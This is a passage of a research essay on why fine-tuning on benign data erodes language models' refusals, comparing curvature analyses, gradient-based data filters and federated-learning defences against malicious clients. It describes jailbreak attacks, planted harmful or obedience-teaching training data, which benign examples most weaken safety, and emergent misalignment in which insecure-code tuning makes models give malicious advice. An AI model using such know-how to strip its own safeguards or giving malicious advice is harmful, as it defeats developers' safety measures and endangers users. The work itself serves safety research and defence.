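| User Hessian, H_U | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] |
| Gradient dissimilarity at w_0 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Relative measure B² at w_0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hessian dissimilarity, δ | 49.5 | 49.5 | about 49.5 |
| Safety curvature along the user gradient, g_Uᵀ H_S g_U | 1 | 100 | 1 |
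| Rise in safety loss at t = 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.453 | 0.0048 |
| Rise in safety loss at t = 0.5 | 0.077 | 7.74 | 0.18 |
| Rise in safety loss once training has converged | 0.5 | 50 | 23.1 |

B does a hundred times as much damage as A at every stage, but the federated measures are identical for the two. The ceiling from the previous section is also the same for all three datasets, at 0.5 when t = 0.1 and 12.5 when t = 0.5. This is close to the true value for B and far too high for A. Hessian dissimilarity fails because it measures the largest difference in curvature in any direction. Here that direction is always the sharp axis, whether or not the user's data push the weights along it.

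The quantity g_Uᵀ H_S g_U identifies B immediately. It combines one client's curvature with the other client's gradient, and none of the standard federated measures does this.

It doesn't pick out C, which can be told apart from A at w_0 only by the curvature of the user loss. For C, the term ½t² H_U g_U in the formula for d moves x by about −¼t². This movement is tiny at first, but it is along the sharp axis. By t = 0.5 it accounts for more than half of the damage, and at the end of training C has done 46 times as much damage as A. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in language models. Fine-tuning starts out nearly at right angles to the directions that matter for safety, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends its path towards them. The paper derives a law from this mechanism in which the damage grows with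 the fourth power of training time.

One federated measure does rank the three datasets correctly. The dissimilarity at the shared optimum, ζ_*, is 0.50 for A, 0.56 for C and 0.99 for B. But it varies only twofold across the datasets, while the damage varies a hundredfold. Measuring it also requires finding that optimum by training on the safety data and the user data together, and anyone who can do that has less need to predict the damage.

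### Earlier expansions, and a test on small networks

Work on continual learning has varied in which of the two tasks it measures. In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) expanded the first task's loss around its minimum. They related forgetting to the curvature of the loss there and to how far the weights then move, treating the direction of movement as random. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same expansion to language models that learn a safety task first, and bounds forgetting using the largest curvature and how much the weights change. The safety task that the models forgot least, SaferDialogues, also had lower curvature.

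Neither approach distinguishes A from B, which have the same safety loss and move the weights equally far. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports a similar difficulty in practice, where forgetting varied a lot with the choice of second task even when the first task was held constant. The paper then examines the second task's gradient and the curvature of the second task's loss along that gradient. In the two-weight example, both numbers are 1 for A, B and C, so measuring either client by itself isn't enough.

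Springer and colleagues have a good argument against treating the direction of a fine-tuning update as random. They show that the expected damage from a random update would be proportional to the average curvature over all the model's weights. That average is tiny because the model has billions of weights and only a few sharp directions. If updates were random, ordinary fine-tuning should therefore be almost harmless, but the experiments with Alpaca and Dolly showed that it often isn't.

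*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) is the most direct test of the combined quantity. Kwapong trained small image classifiers, with at most about 270,000 weights, to tell one pair of classes apart and then another. Early in training on the second task, Kwapong measured the length of H_A g_B, the old task's curvature matrix applied to the new task's gradient. (In the two-weight example, the length of H_S g_U is also 1, 100 and 1.) In the three setups where the network had learned the old task well, the rank correlation between this length and the eventual forgetting was between 0.71 and 0.79, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

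In a fourth setup the network reached only 78% accuracy on the old task, and the correlation fell to 0.02 when the tasks had separate outputs and 0.19 when they shared them. Kwapong traced the failure mainly to the gradient remaining on the old task, which was 2–7% as long as the new task's gradient in the well-learned setups but 38–94% as long in the poorly learned one. With separate outputs, the slope term accounted for more than half of the estimated damage, and a measure of curvature can't detect that term's contribution. With shared outputs, most of the damage still came from curvature, and Kwapong has no firm explanation for why the measure didn't capture it.

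Another result is less encouraging for forecasts made at w_0. Kwapong also tried a version that used only a summary of the old task, stored when training on it finished, and combined H_A g_B with the corresponding term for the new task's curvature. When forgetting was slow, this version ranked the runs about as well as one with full access to the old data. When forgetting was fast, its correlation dropped to 0.40 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, because the weights soon moved to a region the summary no longer described. A language model that loses most of its refusals in 25 steps seems closer to the fast case.

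### Is the safety gradient really zero?

Much of the argument above depends on g_S being zero or close to it. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is optimal for each safety skill. They call this idealised and say their main results hold under weaker conditions. Under the idealised assumption, the damage is approximately ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities change when the weights move in each direction. F takes the place of H_S, and the two are equal if the model fits the safety data exactly.

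*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that developers pretrain for so many steps that the gradient becomes small, and that curvature then dominates forgetting. This argument is harder to apply to safety training, which is much shorter.

There is some indirect evidence from language models. Guo and colleagues gave a Llama model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then estimated F from its gradients on 100 of those examples. In most layers, the largest eigenvalues, which measure sensitivity in the most sensitive directions, were about a hundred times smaller than before the extra training. For this kind of estimate, the largest eigenvalue in any block of weights is at least the squared length of the average gradient there, so the upper limit on the length of g_S fell by a factor of about ten. But the gradients were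 measured on examples the model had been trained on, and the limit was much looser for the original model, even though its developer had already trained it to refuse.

We might also expect g_S to be nonzero in commercial models, because developers train on refusals and helpful answers in the same post-training process. If they minimise the sum of the two losses, the safety and helpfulness gradients end up equal and opposite, but not necessarily zero. If they are nonzero, a user whose data resemble the developer's helpfulness data would start with a gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient, even if the data were innocent. In federated terms, w_0 would be the shared optimum of a safety client and a helpfulness client, and the length of g_S would be their ζ_*. This is speculative, but it might be one way to explain Qi and colleagues' suggestion that helpfulness and harmlessness are in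 tension.

How much does a small leftover gradient matter? Ignoring the term g_Sᵀ H_U g_U, slope and curvature do equal damage when

t = 2|g_S · g_U| / (g_Uᵀ H_S g_U)

Suppose g_S is 5% as long as g_U and points in exactly the opposite direction. Curvature then overtakes slope at t = 0.1 for dataset A and at t = 0.001 for dataset B. A small safety gradient therefore matters for long only if training on the user's data moves the weights in a direction where the safety loss is fairly flat.

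Guo and colleagues' results are at least compatible with damage that doesn't depend on conflict. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of explicitly harmful data, and fine-tuned the Llama model on them. The attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing examples with less conflict helped, but it did not come close to preserving the model's refusals. (Their reference was a gradient on harmful answers rather than g_S itself, so this is not an exact test of the slope term.)

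The same experiments give a reason not to rely on H_S at w_0. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as at the aligned checkpoint, while in the middle layers it had fallen further. Some of that increase may reflect larger safety gradients, since Guo and colleagues estimate the matrix from gradients. Even so, a quadratic approximation with a fixed H_S can't be accurate over a distance at which the quantities it uses change this much.

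### A client that never returns

So far the comparison has used only the clients' losses, but federated learning and fine-tuning differ in their training schedules. In fine-tuning, the safety client trains first, the user client trains second, and the process ends without averaging.

Sequential federated learning looks more similar to fine-tuning. Clients take turns training, and each passes its weights directly to the next. This suits, for example, hospitals that want to train a shared model without a central server. In *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu (2023) point out that client drift is a problem in this setting too, but they prove better convergence guarantees for taking turns than for averaging when clients differ strongly.

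A follow-up by Li and Lyu (2024), *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, adds lower bounds. In each of R rounds, all N clients train once, in a fresh random order. For strongly convex losses, the part of the error that comes from differences between clients is at most of the order of

βζ_*²/(μ²NR²)

where β and μ are again the largest and smallest curvatures of the clients' losses. The corresponding term for averaging has no N in the denominator, which is the advantage of taking turns. Both terms shrink only with the number of rounds. More local steps at each client do nothing to reduce them.

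This theory therefore depends on returning to every client many times. The strongly convex bound requires at least 6β/μ rounds, which is 600 for datasets A and B. Safety training followed by fine-tuning is at most one round, and its order isn't random because the user data always comes last, so the bounds don't apply to it. Li and Lyu also acknowledge that their lower bounds are loose when there are few rounds.

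In the original one-weight example, the safety client's return visits limit how far the weight moves from the shared optimum at w = 2. If the two clients take turns indefinitely, with three steps each and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight eventually swings between about 0.7 and 3.2, and the safety loss never exceeds 21. With a learning rate of 0.01, the swing narrows to between 1.86 and 2.10. If the safety client never returns, the weight goes to 10 and the safety loss to 200, and a smaller learning rate only delays this.

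Continual learning describes the sequence of events better. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view of commercial fine-tuning services, where the provider first aligns the model using its own safety data and a user then uploads a dataset. The task is to learn from the user's data without forgetting the safety data. The provider controls the training procedure, so it could bring its safety data back at any point during fine-tuning, which would make the process much more like federated learning. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't use the developer's safety data and would have to find or write a substitute.

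### How much is lost by training in sequence

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training in sequence can be permanently worse than training on both objectives together. One of their objectives is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the answers that people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected. The sequential method takes T steps on preferences and then T steps on the example answers. Fernando and colleagues compare the result with the lowest achievable value of

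λ × (preference loss) + (1 − λ) × (fine-tuning loss)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. They show that there are datasets for which the gap stays above a positive constant however large T becomes.

The theorem assumes that the model scores each answer with a linear function of its weights and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, and that the features of each answer have limited size. This would describe a language model in which only the last layer is trainable. Both phases must also have the same number of steps.

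The proof constructs a model with one weight, w, and one training example for each objective. After simplification, the losses are

preference loss = log(1 + e^(5 + w/2)) and fine-tuning loss = log(1 + e^(−w/2))

The preference-training loss falls as w decreases, and the fine-tuning loss falls as w increases. Their average is lowest at w = −5. Preference training pushes w far below that, where its own gradient becomes small and the fine-tuning gradient is close to its maximum. Fine-tuning then quickly undoes the preference training and carries w past zero, where the average loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum.

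This is a valid proof that the problem exists, but the two examples are designed to conflict at every value of w, so it doesn't show how common such datasets are. A lasting gap also doesn't imply much harm. Even dataset A, the mildest of the three in the two-weight example, leaves a gap, because training on it to the end gives an average loss of 0.25 when 0.125 is possible. Sequential training is suboptimal for any two clients with strongly convex losses and different optima, so knowing that it is suboptimal doesn't help to separate harmful datasets from harmless ones.

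Fernando and colleagues propose training on both clients' data throughout. Each step of their method, ALRIGHT, uses the preference data with probability λ and the example answers otherwise. Under the same assumptions about the model, the expected gap shrinks to zero at a rate of order log T/√T. A variant, MAXRIGHT, trains on whichever objective is currently further from its optimum, after weighting by λ.

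They tested training on preferences first and example answers second, using Pythia-1B, a small open model. The sequentially trained models favoured the example answers, even with five passes of preference training for each pass of fine-tuning. ALRIGHT produced a more even range of compromises, and MAXRIGHT generally came closest to the best value on both losses at once.

The larger experiment used Llama-3-8B with LoRA. With λ = 0.25, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the ALRIGHT model's answers to the reference answers 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the sequential model. With λ = 0.75, ALRIGHT also scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (75.5% to 72.7%), though the two models' MMLU scores were level with equal weights. The gains in win rate are large, but they are limited evidence about safety erosion. The reference model in this experiment was trained on the example answers,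 which in Fernando and colleagues' setup means that preference training came second. The sequential model therefore did badly on the objective it had trained on most recently, which forgetting can't easily explain. The benchmarks also measured preferred answers and general knowledge, not whether the model still refused harmful requests.

Training on both objectives at every step achieved win rates of 82–88%, similar to ALRIGHT's, but took up to 58% longer than sequential training. Alternating between the objectives, as ALRIGHT does, added almost no time.

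Keeping the safety client involved may also make the user's task harder to learn. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a base model, rather than an aligned checkpoint, on user data and safety data together. Over 300 steps, more than 35% of the gradients conflicted, and harmful prompts in the user's data made the conflict worse. But two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time, so 35% is not obviously high and might even be lower than chance.

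## Do gradient comparisons identify the data that erode safety?

The user gradient g_U is an average over many examples, and some may weaken refusals much more than others. If a provider could find those examples, it could delete them and train on the rest. Several research groups have tried to do this, mostly by comparing each user example's gradient with gradients on harmful answers.

### What the comparison measures

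He, Xia and Henderson (2024) introduced the approach in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They took a set of harmful requests and paired each one with a harmful answer and with a refusal. Let g_harm be the average gradient of the loss on the harmful answers, g_safe the average gradient on the refusals, and g(z) the gradient on a single user example z. The score of z is then

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

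The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each response. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), which later summarised the results, reports that fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring benign examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the high-scoring examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

The score has a simple interpretation. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, g_harm − g_safe is the gradient of

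m = log p(refusal) − log p(harmful answer)

averaged over the harmful requests. Call m the refusal margin. The score equals g(z) · ∇m, and a small training step on z lowers the margin by about η × score(z).

This helps to explain why a comparison at the aligned checkpoint can be informative even if g_S is almost zero there. Imagine a model that can respond to a harmful request with either one refusal or one harmful answer, and that refuses 99% of the time. In that case g_safe is −0.01∇m and g_harm is 0.99∇m. The gradient on refusals has nearly vanished, but the gradient on harmful answers is almost at full length and lies along the same line. If the margin is roughly linear in the weights, the curvature term from the earlier expansion also depends on this line:

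g_Uᵀ H_S g_U ≈ 0.0099 (g_U · ∇m)²

So the score measures how far an example pushes the weights along the direction in which the safety loss is sharp. It keeps the sign, which squaring removes, so it can distinguish data that encourage compliance from data that encourage refusal. This is only a sketch, because real models face many harmful requests, each with many possible answers.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of this kind directly. The margin S is the model's raw score for starting its response with "I" (as in a typical refusal) minus its raw score for starting with "Sure". The harmfulness score of a user example is the inner product of ∇S with the gradient update the example produces in training. One held-out harmful request is enough to compute ∇S, and scoring a dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning.

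The score provably approximates the effect of leaving the example out of training. The main term is proportional to η and the error to nη², where n is the number of steps. The relative error therefore grows with nη, the total amount of training, and the approximation is most accurate for short runs. The proof covers a score averaged over all the weights reached during training, whereas the practical version uses only the aligned checkpoint.

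Despite these shortcuts, GradShield is very good at finding harmful examples planted in a dataset. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 explicitly harmful examples and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate was 98% without a defence and 1% with GradShield. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, reduced it to 7%. GradShield's advantage was larger when the 100 added examples had no openly harmful content but trained the model to adopt a more obedient identity. In that test, GradShield reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 1%, while Llama Guard reduced it only to 53%.

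These results provide little evidence about purely benign fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used Alpaca as one of their benign datasets, and its scores were generally lower than those of the harmful sets. Yet in experiments by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on Alpaca alone eroded safety. A method may be able to separate planted harmful examples from Alpaca even if it can't rank the examples within Alpaca by their effect on safety.

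### Filtering nearly a million examples

Reddy and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, compresses each example's gradient so that comparing huge numbers of them becomes affordable. In each layer, the gradient is a matrix with one entry per weight. Random projections shrink it to a 32-by-32 matrix, and the method then approximates that matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example z and a reference example r is

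s(z, r) = Σ (u(z) · u(r)) (v(z) · v(r))

where the sum runs over layers. This equals the inner product of the two approximated gradients. To save time, SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, those closest to the output. An earlier version of the technique also corrected for curvature, using an inverse Hessian, but Reddy and colleagues dropped this because they only needed a ranking.

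They applied the method to Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset with 939,343 examples. A small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, processed all of them in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The reference set was 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, SafeRLHF. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 that was most similar to these responses and called the rest SafeTulu.

The main test was an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to each harmful request. The table shows attack success rates after training, averaged over three runs.

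| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that SafeTulu reduces attack success by up to 22%. This is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, equal to 10.7 percentage points. The relative reduction for the 8B Llama model is larger, at 40%, but amounts to only 4.7 points, and removing random examples instead achieved a 2.0-point reduction. On a different attack, which spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns, SafeTulu reduced success by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, coding and mathematics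 mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on all the data.

The ranking is clearly informative, because SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate for all four models, none of which was the small model that did the scoring. But most attacks that succeed without filtering still succeed with it. Removing more data doesn't help. With 40% removed, the 1B Llama model's attack success rate was 39.0%, compared with 38.0% without filtering.

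One reason might be that the filter also removes safety training data. It removed 39% and 41% of two Tulu 3 subsets built to teach models about harmful requests, roughly twice the overall rate. At least one of the removed examples was a plain refusal. In the sketch above, refusals should have low scores, so SimpleLoRIF may be responding partly to the subject of the request rather than to how the answer handles it. The formula from He and colleagues subtracts similarity to refusals, so it should do better here, but it reduced attacks less in this comparison.

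### Ranking the middle of the dataset

Picking out the worst examples is easier than ordering all of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, set out to do the harder task with a method called SQSD. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied FedAvg.) Their reference directions are differences between whole sets of weights. To get the danger direction, they fine-tune the model on harmful examples and subtract its original weights. The safety direction comes from training the model to prefer safe answers. For each module m, meaning one of the weight matrices that fine-tuning adjusts, the score uses the update ΔW_m that a single step on example z would cause:

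SQSD(z) = Σ_m (ΔW_m / ‖ΔW_m‖) · (V_danger,m − V_safety,m)

Both direction vectors have length 1 in each module. Dividing by ‖ΔW_m‖ does the same for the update, so only its direction counts.

Wang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly, drew five groups of 1,000 from successive parts of the ranking, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group using LoRA. If the ranking is right, the attack success rate should fall from each group to the next. It did so in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. He and colleagues' gradient score managed this in one of six. The results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly show the difference:

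| Scoring method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| SQSD without dividing by length | 13.1% | 31.6% | 41.3% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The reward model in the last row rates how safe each example's text is. Across all the settings, its highest-risk and lowest-risk groups differed by 43.8 points on average, surprisingly close to the 49.9 for SQSD. This suggests that methods that judge content can detect much of the danger in benign data, although researchers in this area often argue that they can't. These methods are worse at ordering the groups in the middle.

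Most of SQSD's power comes from the danger direction. Used alone, it gave 68.4% for the highest-risk group and 3.8% for the lowest, although it put the groups in between in the wrong order. The safety direction alone gave 27.1% and 6.2%. We would expect this if gradients on refusals provide little information once a model already refuses reliably.

However, SQSD computes its gradients at weights where small movements have a large effect on safety, rather than at the aligned checkpoint. For the danger direction, this means a checkpoint from partway through a fine-tuning run. When Wang and colleagues used less sensitive weights, the attack success rate of the supposedly riskiest group fell from 71.3% to 38.4%, and the groups no longer ranked in the predicted order. The method is therefore less of a forecast than it first appears, because it needs two training runs to build the directions and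 another to find a good checkpoint before it can score any data.

The scores can at least be reused on other models. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the five groups for the 32B version, where the groups' attack success rates ranged from 28.9% down to 2.0%. They also ordered the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but even the lowest-risk group had an attack success rate of 28.0% on that model.

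### Does the length of the gradient matter?

SQSD discards the length of the gradient, and its ranking fails without this step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to short responses, which tend to get high raw scores whether or not they do more damage. But in the experiments of Bach and colleagues, training on the examples with the longest gradients did the most harm, both in the Qwen model discussed earlier and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's attack success rate rose from 3.2% to 15.1% after training on those examples, compared with 9.8% for a random selection and 4.9% for examples with gradients of middling length.

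Long gradients probably don't do this damage just by making the steps longer. Bach and colleagues trained with AdamW, which rescales gradients so that doubling the length of every example's gradient hardly changes the steps. The quadratic formula for plain gradient descent therefore explains their result poorly, even though it predicts the right ordering.

Gradient length seems more likely to identify a type of example, such as the terse answers already mentioned. Bach and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length. Over a sequence of four fine-tuning tasks, clipping reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average attack success rate only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Choosing examples with medium-length gradients reduced it to 10.2%, and choosing those with the shortest gradients reduced it to 8.4%, with a loss of 0.8 points in task performance.

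They also tested whether the length of an example's gradient was related to its direction. Alignment training moves a model away from its pretrained weights, and fine-tuning might push it back. In parts of the final layer, gradient length was correlated with how closely the gradient lined up with the direction back to the pretrained weights, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.41. They found no link in the middle layers.

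Gradient length is attractive because it doesn't require harmful answers or refusals for comparison. But it is only a proxy, and should work best on datasets where the unusual examples are also the harmful ones.

### Comparing internal representations

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, argue that gradients are too noisy and use the model's activations instead, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads a text. They take 100 harmful requests and average the activations for responses that comply and for responses that refuse. The difference between the two averages is a compliance direction, v. The score of a user example is

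(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average activation for the user's answer and h(y) is the average for the answer the model would have given itself. Writing out the model's own answer to every prompt would be slow, so in practice the last token of the prompt stands in for h(y). All this happens in one layer, which the method chooses by how clearly it separates compliance from refusal.

Zhang and colleagues also used the compliance direction to examine what fine-tuning changes. After benign fine-tuning, the model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations for harmful requests had shifted towards compliance. The model apparently still detects harmful requests but answers them.

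To test the filter, they removed the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained on the rest using LoRA. On a set of direct harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then had an attack success rate of 32.5%, compared with 61.8% without filtering and 52.0% with He and colleagues' score. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 26.8%, 61.8% and 60.3%. Before fine-tuning, the two models had rates of 11.0% and 9.5%, so even the better filter prevented only about three-fifths of the rise. Some rows for the competing methods are identical across models or across opposite ends of a ranking, which looks like a copying error, so I would not put much weight on the exact gaps between methods.

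The methods also flag different kinds of data as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions with longer answers were more likely to weaken safety, whereas Bach and colleagues found that terse answers were the problem. In six of eleven major subsets of Tulu 3, the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than the ones it kept, and in two they were longer. The removed examples included many simple coding tasks, word problems solved step by step in prose, and transcripts in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers might teach a general habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive and have not tested whether any of them causes the damage.

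Perhaps several kinds of benign data erode safety, and each method finds some of them. Or the scores may reflect features that merely accompany the harmful property in a particular dataset. Removing only the crash transcripts from Tulu 3 and retraining would be an easy first test.

### A signal that appears only after the damage

Insecure code is a harder test because the training data look little like the resulting harm. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could reveal the connection. They compared the harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to non-coding questions with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code.

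The measure of success was the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The AUC was 0.604 for a 32B Qwen model that had already been fine-tuned on the insecure code, and 0.865 for a 24B Mistral model.

These numbers come from models that were already misaligned. Before the training that misaligned them, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. A provider that used the Mistral model to check the data beforehand would have done slightly worse than chance. SimpleLoRIF might help trace the cause after a model becomes misaligned, but in this case it would have given no useful warning.

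The result resembles dataset C in the two-weight example, whose harm the initial gradient did not reveal. As training moves the weights, gradients that were unrelated at the start can come to point the same way. Reference answers borrowed from another model can also be misleading. When the misaligned Qwen model processed the Mistral model's harmful answers, the AUC dropped to 0.247, meaning that secure code usually looked more dangerous than insecure code. When the Mistral model processed the Qwen model's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.832.

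### Why data with little conflict can still do damage

If gradient conflict caused the erosion, training on the least conflicting examples should be nearly harmless. As described earlier, Guo and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost much of its refusal behaviour even when they fine-tuned it on the 100 Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data. They also used a method from *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) to select examples whose gradients were not outliers. They repeated both tests on two versions of the model that had extra refusal training and an attack success rate of zero before fine-tuning.

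| Starting checkpoint | 100 random examples | 100 least similar to harmful data | 100 least outlying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

For the first two checkpoints, avoiding similarity to harmful data prevented about a third of the rise in attack success. For the third checkpoint, it prevented only a seventh, and selecting data to avoid outliers did worse than selecting at random. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

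Other experiments with the same model and dataset gave very different results. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the lowest scores under He and colleagues' method. Attack success rates on three tests fell from between 7.9% and 11.0% for the original model to between 0.5% and 4.0% after training. Here low conflict did protect the model, and even seemed to make it safer.

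The studies differ most obviously in how they trained their models. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which Guo and colleagues found prevented the collapse even with unselected Alpaca examples. But updating all the weights doesn't explain the failure by itself. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's weights on their five groups, with a learning rate a tenth of the one Guo and colleagues used, and attack success ranged from 10.7% for the highest-risk group to 2.6% for the lowest. The models and tests differ too, so nobody has yet isolated the cause, but the size of the weight updates is a good candidate.

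An accurate ranking of training examples can still fail to protect a model's safety, because it compares the examples with each other and not with the amount of damage the model can withstand. Suppose the refusal margin for some request starts at 4.6, which corresponds to a 99% chance of refusal in the two-answer sketch. Each training step lowers the margin by 0.5 on high-scoring data, 0.3 on random data and 0.2 on low-scoring data. After 25 steps, the margin has fallen by 12.5, 7.5 or 5, so it is below zero in every case and the model will probably comply. With steps half as large, only the high-scoring data push the margin below zero. With steps a fifth as large, none of the data do. The ranking is equally accurate at all three step sizes, but the choice of data changes the likely outcome only at the middle one.

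This example assumes that even the lowest-scoring data reduce the margin. In Zhang and colleagues' results, however, the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples seemed to strengthen refusals, so Guo and colleagues' results probably have another explanation. The scores describe the effect of a small step from the aligned checkpoint, but the steps in Guo and colleagues' runs were large enough to change the curvature of the safety loss and damage the model's general ability. Once the weights have moved that far, an example that was harmless at the start may no longer be. Guo and colleagues also scored examples only by their similarity to harmful data, without comparing them to refusals, so they might have selected examples that weaken refusals without making harmful answers much more likely.

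Low scores do not reliably identify safe data, even under gentler training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Dolly examples that He and colleagues' method rated safest led to attack success rates of 12.1% to 31.5%, higher than after fine-tuning on random examples on all three tests. The same happened with two other models. Gradient length could explain this. If the score isn't adjusted for length, an example with a very long gradient can end up at either extreme, depending on small differences in direction. Both ends of the ranking would then fill with the unusual examples that Bach and colleagues found to be harmful.

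A fine-tuning provider can therefore use a filter to reduce the damage for a given training method, but would still have to test the finished model. GradShield, for example, trains on all the data first, tests the resulting model, and filters the data only if the model fails.

### Can a server recognise an unsafe client?

A federated server has no individual examples to rank, so it has to judge a client's whole dataset from the updated weights. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where some clients train on harmful answers and others on ordinary conversations. They found that a server could hardly tell the unsafe clients from the benign ones by comparing their models.

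Standard defences look for updates that lie unusually far from the rest, much as gradient dissimilarity does. They have the same weakness, because honest clients with different data also send different updates, and distance alone isn't enough to tell which differences are dangerous.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, report a defence that uses a different signal. Their clients train with LoRA, whose added matrices come in pairs, A and B. The defence takes the change in the B matrices of the first transformer layer, strings the numbers together into a vector x, and computes

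probability that the update is malicious = σ(a · x + c)

where σ converts any number into a probability. The values of a and c come from a classifier trained in advance on updates with known labels. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight in the average, and skips a round altogether if nearly everyone looks suspicious.

Tao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, using real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat as the benign data. They used a classifier called MD-Judge to measure the share of safe responses to harmful requests. With only benign clients, FedAvg scored 75.8%. When 30% of the clients were malicious, it scored 14.8%, and the best of seven conventional defences raised this only to 20.6%. Three versions of Safe-FedLLM scored between 66.0% and 77.1%. In the most successful version, each client trains a second set of LoRA matrices, which the server uses only for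 detection and never adds to the shared model.

The pattern was the same when the benign conversations came from another collection, WildChat. FedAvg dropped from 53.9% to 7.9%, all seven conventional defences scored slightly lower, and Safe-FedLLM recovered to between 51.4% and 54.8%. However, one version of Safe-FedLLM gave less helpful answers, scoring 3.02 on a test of general quality, compared with 3.95 for plain FedAvg.

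A server can identify unsafe clients from their weights if it has information about what harmful updates look like. The danger direction gives SQSD the same advantage. The classifier therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of harm it is supposed to catch. Tao and colleagues also note that updates change in character as training goes on, so two of the three versions stop revising their classifications after the early rounds.

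The malicious clients in these tests trained on openly harmful answers, which are much easier to detect than benign data that happen to erode refusals. Even without malicious clients, the model trained on WildChat gave safe responses 22 percentage points less often than the one trained on LMSYS-Chat. Safe-FedLLM treats both collections as benign, so it is not designed to close that gap.

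## Can the damage from a whole dataset be forecast?

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has to decide whether to accept a dataset before training on it. It needs to estimate how much safety the model will lose, given the dataset, the starting model and the training settings, and a ranking of the examples doesn't provide that estimate. Some researchers try to predict the loss from the geometry of the weights. Others use the model's activations, or have another language model read the data.

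### The fourth-power law

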